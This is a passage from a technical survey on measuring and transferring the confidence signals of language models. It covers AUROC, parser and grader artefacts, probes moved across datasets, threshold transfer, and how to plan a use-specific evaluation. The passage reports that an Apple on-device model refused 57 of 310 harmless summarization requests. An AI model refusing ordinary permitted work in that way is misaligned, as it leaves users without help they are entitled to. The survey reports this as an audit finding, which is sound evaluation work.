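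Cacioli ran his validity screen, with a cut of 90, on the answers that Yang and colleagues released. He screened each combination of model and question set separately. The share of combinations judged Invalid ranged from 19% with one prompting method to 60% with another, although the models and questions were the same.

Part of this range may come from the fixed cut, since a prompt that moves a model's confidence values from around 85 to around 95 can change the verdict without changing the AUROC. Some models failed regardless of the questions. With the basic prompt, Qwen1.5 7B was Invalid on all ten sets, used at most six distinct confidence values on any of them, and had an average AUROC of .501. All 11 models date from 2024, so the range could differ for current models.

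The prompt can also change the AUROC of signals that the model does not put into words. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested several such signals on three sets of open questions, first with a plain prompt and then with five example answers added. For Llama 3.1 8B, the examples raised the average AUROC of a score based on token probabilities from .62 to .76. The average for a score based on how much the model's answers varied in meaning rose only from .76 to .77. A developer comparing the two scores would therefore have found a large gap with the plain prompt and almost none with the examples.

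*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) is a larger audit of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested each model on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, using five versions of the question prompt. They asked for confidence in a follow-up message, once as a decimal and once as a percentage, so they could reword that request without changing the answer.

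With one version of the question prompt, the parser found a confidence value in only 0.2% of Mistral 7B's follow-up responses on a sentiment classification test, compared with 98.8% for a version that gave no explicit instruction. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the 0.2% to 32%. The software cut off each follow-up response after eight tokens, which may have contributed, since a response that began with a full sentence would have had no room for the number. An average over all the prompts would have hidden this failure.

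The five main models were very overconfident on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option benchmark, under both wordings. Each model's average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above its accuracy when the researchers asked for decimals, and 32 to 77 points above when they asked for percentages. The size of the gap changed considerably for one model. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured calibration rather than AUROC, so their audit does not show how much the wording affects discrimination.

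Rewording the question can also change which answers are wrong, which can change AUROC. On the sentiment test, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across four prompts ranged from 3 points for Qwen 2.5 3B to 92 points for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The 92-point gap may partly be a scoring problem, because that model writes out its reasoning before it answers and the software allowed only 32 tokens for the response. Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to the prompt.

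### A prompt that stopped models from answering

Cacioli's preregistered study tested seven small models on trivia questions, and all seven were Invalid with the 0 to 100 confidence format. He also tried a prompt with ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", on the same questions. He had predicted that at least two of the models would no longer be Invalid with it.

None of the seven models recovered. Accuracy fell to 4.2% or less in five of the seven, which had answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly with the numeric prompt. Gemma 2 9B answered one of 523 questions correctly. The other two models did better on the responses that the parser could read, but it could read only 31% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 14% of those from a small model distilled from R1. The screen had too little data to classify six models, and the seventh was still Invalid.

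The wording of the prompt probably explains the result. As printed, it tells the model to classify its confidence in "the answer above" and to give no reasoning or explanation, but it never asks for an answer. Many models may therefore have named a confidence class without giving an answer. This makes the result weak evidence against verbal confidence scales, and Cacioli limits the conclusion to this prompt.

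The seven Invalid verdicts for the numeric format also depend on the procedure, because most of the larger models in the atlas fail at the same cut of 50. The earlier version of the screen also rejected any signal that put more than 95% of answers on the same side of the cut, but the current version only issues a warning. One model gave high confidence to 94.9% of its errors, just under the current threshold of 95%, so its verdict might be different today.

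The models' average confidence was lower on questions that more of them got wrong, with a rank correlation of .50 across the 524 questions. Cacioli concludes that the models have useful information about difficulty, but that very little of it appears in the confidence they state under such a minimal prompt.

### When the software supplies the confidence value

The atlas parser looked for a number after the word "Confidence". If there was none, it took the first whole number from 0 to 100 in the response, and if that failed, it recorded a confidence of 50. For GPT-oss-120B, it recorded this default for 980 of 1,500 questions. The model never gave a confidence of 50 itself. The first version of the atlas treated the defaults as the model's own ratings and reported an AUROC of .530. Cacioli later removed them, and the AUROC on the 518 genuine responses was .800.

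The published accuracies make it possible to reconstruct how this happened. The genuine responses include 464 correct and 54 wrong answers, and the defaults include about 882 correct and 98 wrong ones. If every genuine confidence value was above 50, the pairs work out as follows:

| Correct answer's confidence | Wrong answer's confidence | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stated | stated | 25,056 | AUROC of .800 | 20,045 |
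| stated | default of 50 | 45,472 | win | 45,472 |
| default of 50 | stated | 47,628 | loss | 0 |
| default of 50 | default of 50 | 86,436 | tie | 43,218 |

The credit adds up to 108,735 out of 204,592 pairs, or .53. The wins and losses in the middle rows nearly cancel, and the ties in the last row, 42% of all pairs, pull the result toward .5. The first version of the atlas described the model's low AUROC as a distinct kind of failure. It also concluded that training methods matter more than size, because a smaller OpenAI model did much better. The second version withdraws both claims.

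The corrected figure of .800 is based on a non-random sample of answers, since the share of missing values ranged from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall. Missing values can also be related to correctness. In the small-model study, the parser failed on 18.8% of responses with correct answers and 10.1% of those with wrong ones.

A working system must also handle answers that have no readable confidence. If it sent them all to a person, its coverage for GPT-oss-120B under this prompt could not exceed 35%, however good the AUROC on the rest. A developer who excludes such answers from the AUROC should therefore still count them when estimating coverage.

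A similar fault made DeepSeek-R1 look as if its confidence pointed the wrong way. The software recorded 71 of R1's responses to the battery's 72 free-text questions as refusals to answer. It also filled in "keep" and "bet" for each refusal, and the grader counted the refusals as wrong. Together with R1's six errors on the two-choice questions, all withdrawn, this made 77 errors, of which the model had apparently kept 71. The rates from the screen then become

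L = 71 ÷ 77 = .922

RBS = .946 − (1 − .922) = .868

The first version of the screening paper reported this value, which corresponds to an AUROC of .07 for the keep-or-withdraw choice. It also reported that R1's accuracy fell from 85% to 11% when a system accepted only the tenth of answers in which R1 was most confident. Without the refusals, accuracy stays near 98%. Cacioli has withdrawn the claim that R1's signal was inverted. The public data do not include the models' full responses to the two-choice questions he kept, so nobody can check for similar faults there.

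Some parsing errors barely change AUROC. R1's responses to MMLU include its reasoning, and the parser took the first confidence value in each response, which was sometimes provisional. The final value was different for 82 questions. Using the final values lowers R1's AUROC from .769 to .766.

A correctly computed confidence value may still not be the one a reader expects, because token-based confidence for a multiple-choice answer can be either the raw probability of the chosen letter or that probability divided by the total for all the valid letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that switching between these definitions changed expected calibration error by .149 on average. The largest change was for Mistral 7B, which had an error of .891 with the raw probability and .066 with the divided one. The total differs from question to question, so the definition can also change how the answers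 rank by confidence, and therefore the AUROC.

### How the grader affects AUROC

Grading can go wrong even when the answer is a single letter. Karmakar and Chatterjee used a scorer that relied mainly on the first character of the response. When they asked five models to reason step by step on a set of science questions, the responses began with words such as "Let" or "Looking", and average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. When they searched the same responses for phrases such as "Final answer", accuracy was 76%. It was 81% when they had each model continue its response with a single letter.

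Open answers leave more room for scoring errors. The software scored the battery's free-text questions by comparing text strings. By Cacioli's count, 83 of the 168 answers it marked wrong were correct, including "(1+√5)/2" where the answer key had "golden ratio". The models had kept 80 of these 83 answers, so the software counted those 80 as confident errors.

If grading errors are random, they pull AUROC toward .5. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for a grader that reverses a share *p* of the labels:

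measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*

With a true AUROC of .80 and 10% of labels reversed, the measured value is .74. The formula is exact only when correct and wrong answers are equally common. The more general version is

measured AUROC = ½ + (true AUROC − ½) × (*a* − *b*)

where *a* is the share of truly correct answers among those the grader marks correct, and *b* is their share among those it marks wrong. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the grader marks 90 correct ones as wrong and 90 wrong ones as wrong, so *b* is .50. It marks 820 as correct, of which 810 really are, so *a* is .99. The measured AUROC is only .65. The same grader therefore does much more damage when the model is accurate, because the few real errors are mixed with an equal number of false ones.

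Grading errors that are related to the confidence signal can raise or lower AUROC. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight confidence methods with seven graders on four models and four sets of questions. Changing only the grader changed the AUROCs and the ranking of the methods. The researchers traced part of the problem to answer length.

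ROUGE-L, a common automatic grader, measures how much of the wording an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", only one word out of six matches. The answer scores .29 and would be marked wrong under a common threshold of .30. A confidence score that multiplies the token probabilities together also tends to be lower for longer answers. The correct answer then gets both a low grade and a low confidence score, which raises the AUROC. With graders of this kind, Santilli and colleagues found that answer length alone could compete with real confidence methods. When a language model did the grading, answer length came last.

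*The Illusion of Progress* shows how much the choice of grader can change AUROC. On questions that people had typed into Google, a token-based confidence score for Mistral 7B had an AUROC of .852 when ROUGE-L graded the answers and .584 when GPT-4o-mini did. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were .709 and .700, so a developer cannot correct for the grader by subtracting a fixed amount. On trivia questions, Llama's AUROC was higher with GPT-4o-mini than with ROUGE-L.

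People agreed more with the language-model graders in both studies. Santilli and colleagues collected four human judgements on each of 450 answers and found that graders based on language models matched those judgements best. *The Illusion of Progress* used 200 answers and reports agreement with people of .72 for GPT-4o-mini and .14 for ROUGE-L. Those answers were deliberately chosen to include cases where the two graders disagreed, so the difference is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

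Language-model graders also make mistakes, and Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model as both the grader and the source of the confidence signal. If the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, it may also grade that answer as correct. The most confident errors are then counted as correct answers, which inflates the AUROC. They recommend checking any language-model grader against human judgements before using it on a new task.

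Researchers can also make a method look better by choosing a favourable grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the most favourable grader for each of 14 confidence methods. One method, which uses the least probable token in the answer, was among the top three in 12.5% of their tests with a standard set of graders and in 50% with its most favourable grader. They suggest computing the AUROC separately with several language-model graders and instructions, then averaging the results. The standard deviation of the estimate was as high as .04 with a single grader, and using four graders roughly halved it. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the graders share, so a sample of human grades is still necessary.

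## What happened when confidence signals were moved to new tasks?

Moving a confidence signal to a new task usually changes the questions, the format and the grading at once. Several recent experiments measured the combined effect. Nearly all of them moved a signal from one research dataset to another, which is an easier test than moving it into real use.

Researchers can measure the loss by comparing a signal's AUROC on the new questions with its AUROC on the old ones, which shows how far a screening result would have misled a developer. They can also compare its AUROC on the new questions with that of a signal trained on those questions, which shows how much the developer could gain by retraining.

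### Probes trained on a different dataset

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, like the ones Alves and Vermeersch used. In *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), three open models solved problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and then judged their own solutions. For each benchmark, Gulati and Wunder trained a probe on activations from the judging step and tested it on the other benchmark without refitting. They compared it with a judge score, which needs no training and is the probability the model gives to "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether its solution is correct.

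| Model | Move | Probe on its original benchmark | Same probe after the move | Probe trained on the new benchmark | Judge score on the new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K to MATH | .879 | .808 | .914 | .822 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH to GSM8K | .914 | .808 | .879 | .848 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K to MATH | .858 | .763 | .888 | .848 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH to GSM8K | .888 | .819 | .858 | .873 |
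| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K to MATH | .813 | .595 | .865 | .696 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH to GSM8K | .865 | .757 | .813 | .697 |

A developer who relied on the probe's AUROC on the original benchmark would have overestimated its AUROC on the new one by .07 to .22. The moved probe's AUROC was also .040 to .270 lower than that of a probe trained on the new benchmark, and none of the six 95% intervals for this difference includes zero.

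The judge score was much more stable. Its AUROC differed between the two benchmarks by at most .026 for any model and was higher than the moved probe's in five of the six cases. The exception was Llama on GSM8K, where the judge score was weak to begin with. The probes had usually had the higher AUROC on their original benchmarks, so a developer who chose on that basis would often have picked the signal that transferred worse.

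The weight precision and token limit changed along with the benchmark. The models ran with 16-bit weights and a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply on GSM8K, and with 8-bit weights and a limit of 4,096 on MATH. The experiment therefore measures the combined loss from all three changes and cannot show how much of it came from the questions.

Gulati and Wunder also tried to stop the probe from relying on superficial cues. They recorded seven features of each solution, such as its length and the number of digits in it, and removed the part of the activations that these features could predict. This made the transfer from GSM8K to MATH much worse. Llama's AUROC fell to .448, which is below chance, and Gemma's fell to .567. This is possibly because they learned how the features relate to the activations on GSM8K. If that relationship is different on MATH, subtracting the predicted part adds error.

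A classifier trained on GSM8K using only the seven features had AUROCs of .77 to .80 on MATH, as good as or better than the transferred probe for Qwen and Llama. When trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, it did worse than the transferred probe, so it isn't a dependable substitute.

### From everyday photographs to medical images

In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) tested a larger change of subject with five open vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For each model, they trained four kinds of probe on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs, then applied the probes to three sets of questions about medical images. SLAKE covers CT, MRI and X-ray images, GMAI-MMBench covers more than 40 clinical tasks, and PATH-VQA covers pathology slides.

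They then retrained some of the probes on local questions, which came from the medical dataset itself. They used 1,000 graded questions for SLAKE and 2,500 for each of the other two datasets, half to train the probe and half to set a threshold. The last two columns in the table below show the share of answers the system could accept with 95% confidence that no more than 20% of accepted answers would be wrong. The figures are for a probe called BICR, and each covers all five models' answers together.

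| Dataset | AUROC, moved probe | AUROC, question text only | AUROC, retrained probe | Accepted, moved probe | Accepted, retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | .695 | .786 | .835 | 6.8% | 37.6% |
| GMAI-MMBench | .627 | .688 | .723 | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| PATH-VQA | .589 | .782 | .831 | 0% | 11.4% |

These figures measure how much local training helped, not how much performance dropped from the original photographs. The moved probes were weak on medical images, and a modest number of local labels improved them considerably. Simple signals that required no training did about as well as the moved probes. One of these, the average uncertainty over the answer's tokens, had AUROCs of .658, .625 and .653 on the three datasets.

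The column for question text comes from a classifier that was not given the image, the answer or the model's activations. It learned from the local labels which kinds of question the models tend to get right, and its AUROC was higher than the moved probe's on all three datasets. Much of the AUROC on these datasets therefore comes from differences in difficulty between kinds of question, as in the earlier example with two question types. The retrained probe's AUROC was only .034 to .058 higher than the text classifier's. But the text classifier could support far fewer accepted answers, 13.3% on SLAKE and none on the other two, because it was worse at identifying the most reliable answers.

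Retraining was not always the best use of the labels. With 500 graded SLAKE questions, the system could accept 48.7% of one strong model's answers if it used all the labels to set a threshold for the moved probe. If it used half of them for retraining, it could accept only 5.1%, because too few labels remained to establish the error rate.

The SLAKE results also apply only to new questions about images that were already in the local sample. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues analysed the data by image instead of by question, the moved probe supported no accepted answers on SLAKE and the retrained one supported 30.6%. This stricter analysis is closer to a hospital's situation, because hospitals receive new images every day.

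### The best signal can change with the text

A developer who screens several signals will usually keep the one with the highest AUROC. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, show how this can go wrong. They trained small models to find the names of people, organizations and places in company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They then tested the models on filings, financial news and general tweets without refitting the models or the confidence signals.

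| Model and signal | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, probability of its labels | .922 | .633 | .615 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, probability of the whole output | .839 | .661 | .626 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, probability of the name itself | .801 | .690 | .721 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, agreement among five samples | .690 | .671 | .682 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, probability of the name itself | .819 | .729 | .638 |

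BERT, an older kind of language model that labels each word instead of generating text, had by far the highest AUROC on filings and the lowest on tweets. For the smaller Qwen model, the probability of the whole output was the best signal on filings, but the probability of the name alone was best on news and tweets.

The output format probably explains part of this. The Qwen models write their results in JSON, a data format with many brackets, quotation marks and fixed labels. After training, the models give these symbols a probability close to 1 on any text, so including them in the score dilutes any uncertainty about the names. A score that leaves them out depends more on the names.

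The smaller Qwen model reached .721 on tweets, but the larger one reached only .638 with the same signal. Zheng and colleagues trained the larger model once and the smaller one three times, so the difference between them is uncertain. Still, we can't assume that the .721 would hold for other models.

Even .721 was of little practical use. On filings, 34.3% of sentences contained an error, but among the 40% with the highest confidence, fewer than 2% did. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and Zheng and colleagues found no signal that could pick out a usefully large group with few errors. For individual names, accepting the 60% with the highest confidence raised the share of correct ones from 30.8% to 42.7%. The signal could still rank names by how likely they were to be correct, but too few were correct for the ranking to make automation safe.

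The signals ranked differently again on calibration. Agreement among samples had a calibration error of .10 to .12 on all three kinds of text, while the probability of the name had errors of .36 to .41. But on news and tweets, accuracy dropped in the group with the highest agreement, because the model often wrongly labelled the same prominent capitalized word as a name in all five samples. A low average calibration error can therefore hide poor accuracy among the answers a system is most likely to accept.

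The tweets were an extreme test because they were not about finance and came from a dataset with different labelling rules. Each test set contained only about 300 sentences.

### Moving a threshold

A developer may also want to reuse a threshold from the benchmark. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this with a 10% limit on the error rate among accepted answers. Their confidence signal was the probability of the chosen option in a multiple-choice question. They set a threshold for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro and applied it to ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options each.

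Moving the threshold from MMLU-Pro to ARC reduced coverage. The moved threshold accepted 28.8% of the ARC answers, while one set on ARC accepted 69.5%. It was too strict for ARC because MMLU-Pro is much harder, and the model has to be very confident there to stay within the limit. For two smaller models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, the moved threshold accepted no answers.

Graded answers from ARC quickly made up the loss:

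| Graded ARC answers | Threshold set on ARC only | Threshold set on both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 28.8% |
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 250 | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

With 25 local answers, no threshold could meet the limit, because even if all 25 were correct, the error rate could still be 11%. With 100 or more, the developer did better by ignoring MMLU-Pro. Giving more weight to the MMLU-Pro questions that most resembled ARC raised coverage from 28.8% to 37.8%, a smaller gain than 100 local answers produced.

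Salem and colleagues also tested thresholds from Natural Questions on TriviaQA, another set of open factual questions. The system accepted no answers, and the researchers concluded that thresholds do not transfer between open-ended datasets. Their results don't support this, because the system also accepted no answers with thresholds set on TriviaQA itself. The confidence signal apparently couldn't meet the 10% limit on TriviaQA even without a transfer, so the test couldn't show whether moving the thresholds reduced coverage.

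A moved threshold can also be too lenient. One was set for Qwen3 4B on ARC with an ordinary prompt, then applied when the model was prompted to reason step by step on the same benchmark. Coverage fell from 87% to 67%, yet the error rate among accepted answers rose from 7% to 20%, twice the limit. A new threshold brought the error rate back to 7%, but coverage fell to 36%. Wording the prompt more formally had almost no effect, so a developer can't tell whether a threshold will still work with a new prompt without testing it.

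A change in the question mix had a smaller effect on average but often pushed the error rate above the 10% limit. Salem and colleagues set thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then tested them on sets where half the questions were hard. For Qwen3 4B, the error rate averaged 9.9% but exceeded 10% in 47% of trials, compared with 11% of trials without the change in mix. The researchers had sorted the questions by the same confidence score that the threshold used, which could exaggerate the effect. When they sorted them by another model's score, the error rate exceeded 10% in 31% of trials.

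Without local labels, a developer would have to guess a threshold. In the medical image experiment, a fixed threshold of .8 accepted at least some answers in 28 combinations of model, probe and dataset. In 12 of the 28, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong.

### Estimators that check another system

Some confidence signals come from a separate model that estimates whether a system's output is correct. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, built such estimators for guardrails, programs that flag harmful requests and attempts to manipulate an AI system. They trained each estimator on 12 of 13 public datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until every dataset had been the test set.

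The researchers describe the resulting AUROCs as high, but the values range from .554 to .781. The best estimator, a fine-tuned version of Microsoft's Phi-4, scored between .732 and .781 for the three guardrails. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored only .554 for one of them. Because every test used an unfamiliar dataset, these figures show how well an estimator can discriminate on new data, but not how much worse it performs there than on familiar data.

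Calibration was poor throughout. The lowest calibration error was .206, from Phi-4 with a guardrail based on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. An estimator that assigned 100% confidence to every decision by the same guardrail would have had an error of .307, so the trained estimator's error was only about a third lower. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise against using the estimated probabilities to estimate a guardrail's accuracy in production.

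The ranking was more useful. With the best estimator for each guardrail, the system could accept between 24% and 36% of the guardrail's decisions at an error rate of 10%. These figures come from thresholds chosen on the pooled test results from all 13 datasets, so a threshold chosen in advance would probably do worse. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Treating Phi-4's estimates as right-or-wrong verdicts was more accurate than trusting every decision, but only on seven to nine of the 13 datasets, depending on the guardrail.

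An average can also hide a problem with one system. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) studied a predictor that monitors a coding agent and stops the run once its confidence that the agent will succeed or fail reaches 95%. The data came from ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents, applied it to the tenth, and compared its confidence with the actual results to measure calibration, not AUROC.

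Across all ten agents, predictions of success were overconfident by only 2 percentage points, and predictions of failure by 11. For GPT-5 mini, the predictor's average confidence in success was 97%, but only 78% of the 235 runs it stopped on a prediction of success would have succeeded. Part of such a gap could arise because the new agent succeeds less often than the others. Cao corrected for this using the agent's actual success rate, which a developer would not know in advance, and a gap of 14 points remained.

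To check whether the training data caused these differences, he trained the predictor on eight agents and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 45 possible pairs. Calibration typically differed little between the two new agents, by 2 points for predictions of success and 4 for predictions of failure. But whichever agents were in the training data, the predictor was overconfident by about 14 points when it predicted success for GPT-5 mini and by about 11 when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6.

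The predictor transferred acceptably to most agents, but a developer who checked only the average would have missed the two exceptions. Cao could not reproduce either error on a second benchmark, TerminalBench. For GPT-5 mini, the test was inconclusive because the predictor's confidence in success never rose high enough there to stop a run. The errors may depend on the combination of agent and benchmark rather than on the agent alone.

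### A deployed model is not a deployment

All of these experiments moved a signal between research datasets. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, came closer to real use by testing an Apple language model that many people already have on their devices. The model has about 3 billion parameters and runs locally. The researchers tested this version because outside developers can use it in their apps. Apple's published results for tasks such as summarization are for a specialized version that those developers can't use.

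On questions from TriviaQA and Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of .471, with an interval from .456 to .485. Its average confidence was 98.8 out of 100, and 67.9% of its answers were both wrong and highly confident. The low AUROC has little to do with Apple or with deployment, since three other models of similar size scored between .47 and .52 on the same questions. Although the model is deployed, this benchmark result does not show how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on the questions people ask in apps.

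The screening result is still a good reason to look for another signal. In a separate test with free-form answers, Pandey and colleagues found that agreement among five samples worked better than stated confidence, with an AUROC of .749 versus .529 on trivia and .789 versus .519 on mathematics.

Two other parts of the audit found failures that an AUROC on factual questions does not measure. When the researchers asked the model 110 questions based on false premises, such as questions about things that do not exist, it answered 69% of them confidently instead of declining or correcting the premise. They also gave it 310 harmless texts to summarize, and it refused 57, while the three comparison models refused none. App users will ask questions with mistaken premises and request summaries of their email, but a benchmark of answerable questions with fixed answers includes neither.

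Experiments that moved confidence signals from one dataset to another often found a loss in AUROC, sometimes a large one. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the AUROC of a language model's confidence on a benchmark with its AUROC on real user traffic.

Part of the difficulty is getting access to the questions that need grading. Faulkner and colleagues point out that privacy rules and contracts often forbid people to read what users write, and some also bar automated systems. They designed their estimators for that situation but tested them only on public datasets.

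### The Epic sepsis model

One well-documented comparison between a developer's AUROC and the AUROC in a hospital involves a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose software manages patient records in many American hospitals, sells the model, which is a statistical formula based on the patient's records, not a language model. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems and reported AUROCs of .76 to .83.

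*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of .63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the threshold examined, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of those involved sepsis. It therefore missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of the stays it flagged did not involve sepsis.

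The change of hospital may not explain all of the difference, because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. The definition affects AUROC in the same way as the choice of grader does for a language model. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. In 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and that it now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

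Later work at Michigan found another reason to be careful with a reported AUROC. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how often the original model gave patients with sepsis a higher risk than patients without it. It did so 87% of the time when they used predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test when sepsis is suspected. The model had apparently relied in part on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and it was close to chance when a warning would have been most useful.

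## What would an evaluation for one particular use have to include?

An evaluation for one use tests the complete system on questions from that use and counts the errors that would do harm there. Suppose an insurance company wants an assistant to answer its staff's questions about policies. An employee on the phone with a customer might ask whether a home policy covers a burst pipe in an empty house. The assistant retrieves policy documents, and a language model writes an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100. The employee sees the answer if the confidence reaches a threshold; otherwise, the question goes to a policy specialist.

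### The use, the harmful errors and the fallback

The company has to write down who will use the assistant, which products it will answer questions about, and what counts as a failure. A wrong answer about what a policy covers can lead an employee to promise a payment the customer is not entitled to, or to turn away a customer with a valid claim. A wrong page reference does little harm. Graders may disagree about which errors count as failures, so the company should decide this before grading starts.

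Some failures come from the system around the model. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure and presents it as current. A technician then acts on it, and no single component appears to have failed. An insurance assistant could do the same with last year's policy wording. Pan and colleagues also count privacy breaches and unauthorized actions as failures, so a correct answer that reveals another customer's details would fail.

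Suppose the company decides that at most 2% of accepted answers may contain a harmful error. If staff ask 2,500 questions a week and the system accepts 70% of the answers, this limit allows up to 35 harmful answers a week, and managers should see that number before they agree to the limit. The other 750 questions go to specialists, so the company must also decide how quickly the specialists will reply and whether they will see the model's draft.

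### Fixing the configuration

A test result applies to one configuration of the system, so the company records the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings, the retrieval software, the date of the policy documents, and the parser with its rule for missing confidence values. It adds the threshold once chosen, then changes nothing until the final test is over. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the company should request a specific dated version, because the provider may change which version a general model name refers to.

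The test materials need checking too. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) found that all 817 questions in his multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, listed the correct option first. A program that always chose the first option would have scored 100% before he shuffled the options and 24.8% afterward.

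### Sampling real questions

The best source of test questions is the log of what staff already ask the specialists. If developers write the questions while reading the policy documents, they tend to use the documents' wording, which makes retrieval easier than it will be in practice.

A simple random sample contains few of the rare questions. Suppose 90% of questions are routine, 8% concern exclusions and 2% concern cancellation deadlines, where an error can leave a customer without insurance. A random sample of 1,430 questions would contain about 29 on cancellation. If the system accepted its answers to 17 of these and all 17 were correct, the true error rate for accepted cancellation answers could still be as high as 16%. The company therefore samples the rarer types more heavily, for example by drawing 830 routine questions, 400 on exclusions and 200 on cancellation.

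To estimate results for the actual traffic, the company reweights the questions by type, as in the earlier benchmark example. A routine question gets a weight of 1.55 and a cancellation question a weight of 0.14.

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* that several answers to the same prompt often share the same mistake. Five answers to each of 200 questions are therefore not equivalent to 1,000 independent tests. If twenty employees ask about the same clause after a storm, their questions aren't independent either, and the company should treat them as one group when it calculates the uncertainty.

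### Grading the answers

Two specialists grade each answer separately, without seeing the model's confidence in it or each other's grade, and a third settles disagreements. A medical study described below divided the work of writing its answer key in a similar way. Three doctors revised ten patient scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

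The company should report how often the graders disagreed. Some of their agreement will be due to chance. If both graders mark 85% of answers correct, they would agree on 74.5% of answers by chance alone. Cohen's kappa is their agreement beyond chance divided by the most they could achieve beyond chance. If they agree on 95% of answers, kappa is (.95 − .745) ÷ (1 − .745), or about .80.

Small grading errors matter when the limit is 2%. If 1% of accepted answers are wrong and graders also mark 1% of the correct ones wrong by mistake, the measured error rate is about 2%, twice the true rate. The company can recheck every accepted answer that a grader marked wrong, because there will be only about 20 in 1,000. It should also recheck a sample of those marked correct, because missed errors make the system look safer than it is.

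A language model can grade more cheaply, but its mistakes may be as common as the errors the company wants to count. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), a model's grades matched human grades on 97% of 336 short trivia answers. Disagreement on 3% of answers is acceptable for many purposes but too high to confirm an error rate below 2%.

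### How many answers the test needs

An observed error rate is only an estimate, so the company compares an upper bound with its limit. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest error rate at which a result with this few errors would still occur at least 5% of the time. If there are no errors in *n* accepted answers, the bound is

upper bound = 1 − .05^(1/*n*)

Zero errors in 299 accepted answers supports an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. But a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would get through 299 answers without an error only 22% of the time.

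A system can make some errors and still pass if the test is larger. Under the 2% limit, a system with 5 errors in 500 accepted answers fails, because the upper bound on its error rate is about 2.1%. With 10 errors in 1,000, the observed rate is still 1%, but the system passes because the upper bound falls to about 1.7%.

| Accepted answers | Most errors allowed for a 2% limit | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Questions needed at 70% coverage |
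|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 44% | about 715 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% | about 1,430 |
| 2,000 | 29 | 98% | about 2,860 |

The last column is larger than the first because withheld answers don't help estimate the error rate among accepted ones. The company still has to grade the withheld answers to compute AUROC. It also needs separate questions for choosing the threshold, since the threshold that performs best on a set of answers usually does so partly by luck.

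### Certified threshold selection

The company may not want to commit to a single threshold before the final test. Certified threshold selection lets it try several on the test set and still limit the chance of choosing a bad one. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, use a version called Learn-then-Test:

1. Split the graded answers into two halves.
2. Use one half to propose thresholds, and order them from strict to lenient.
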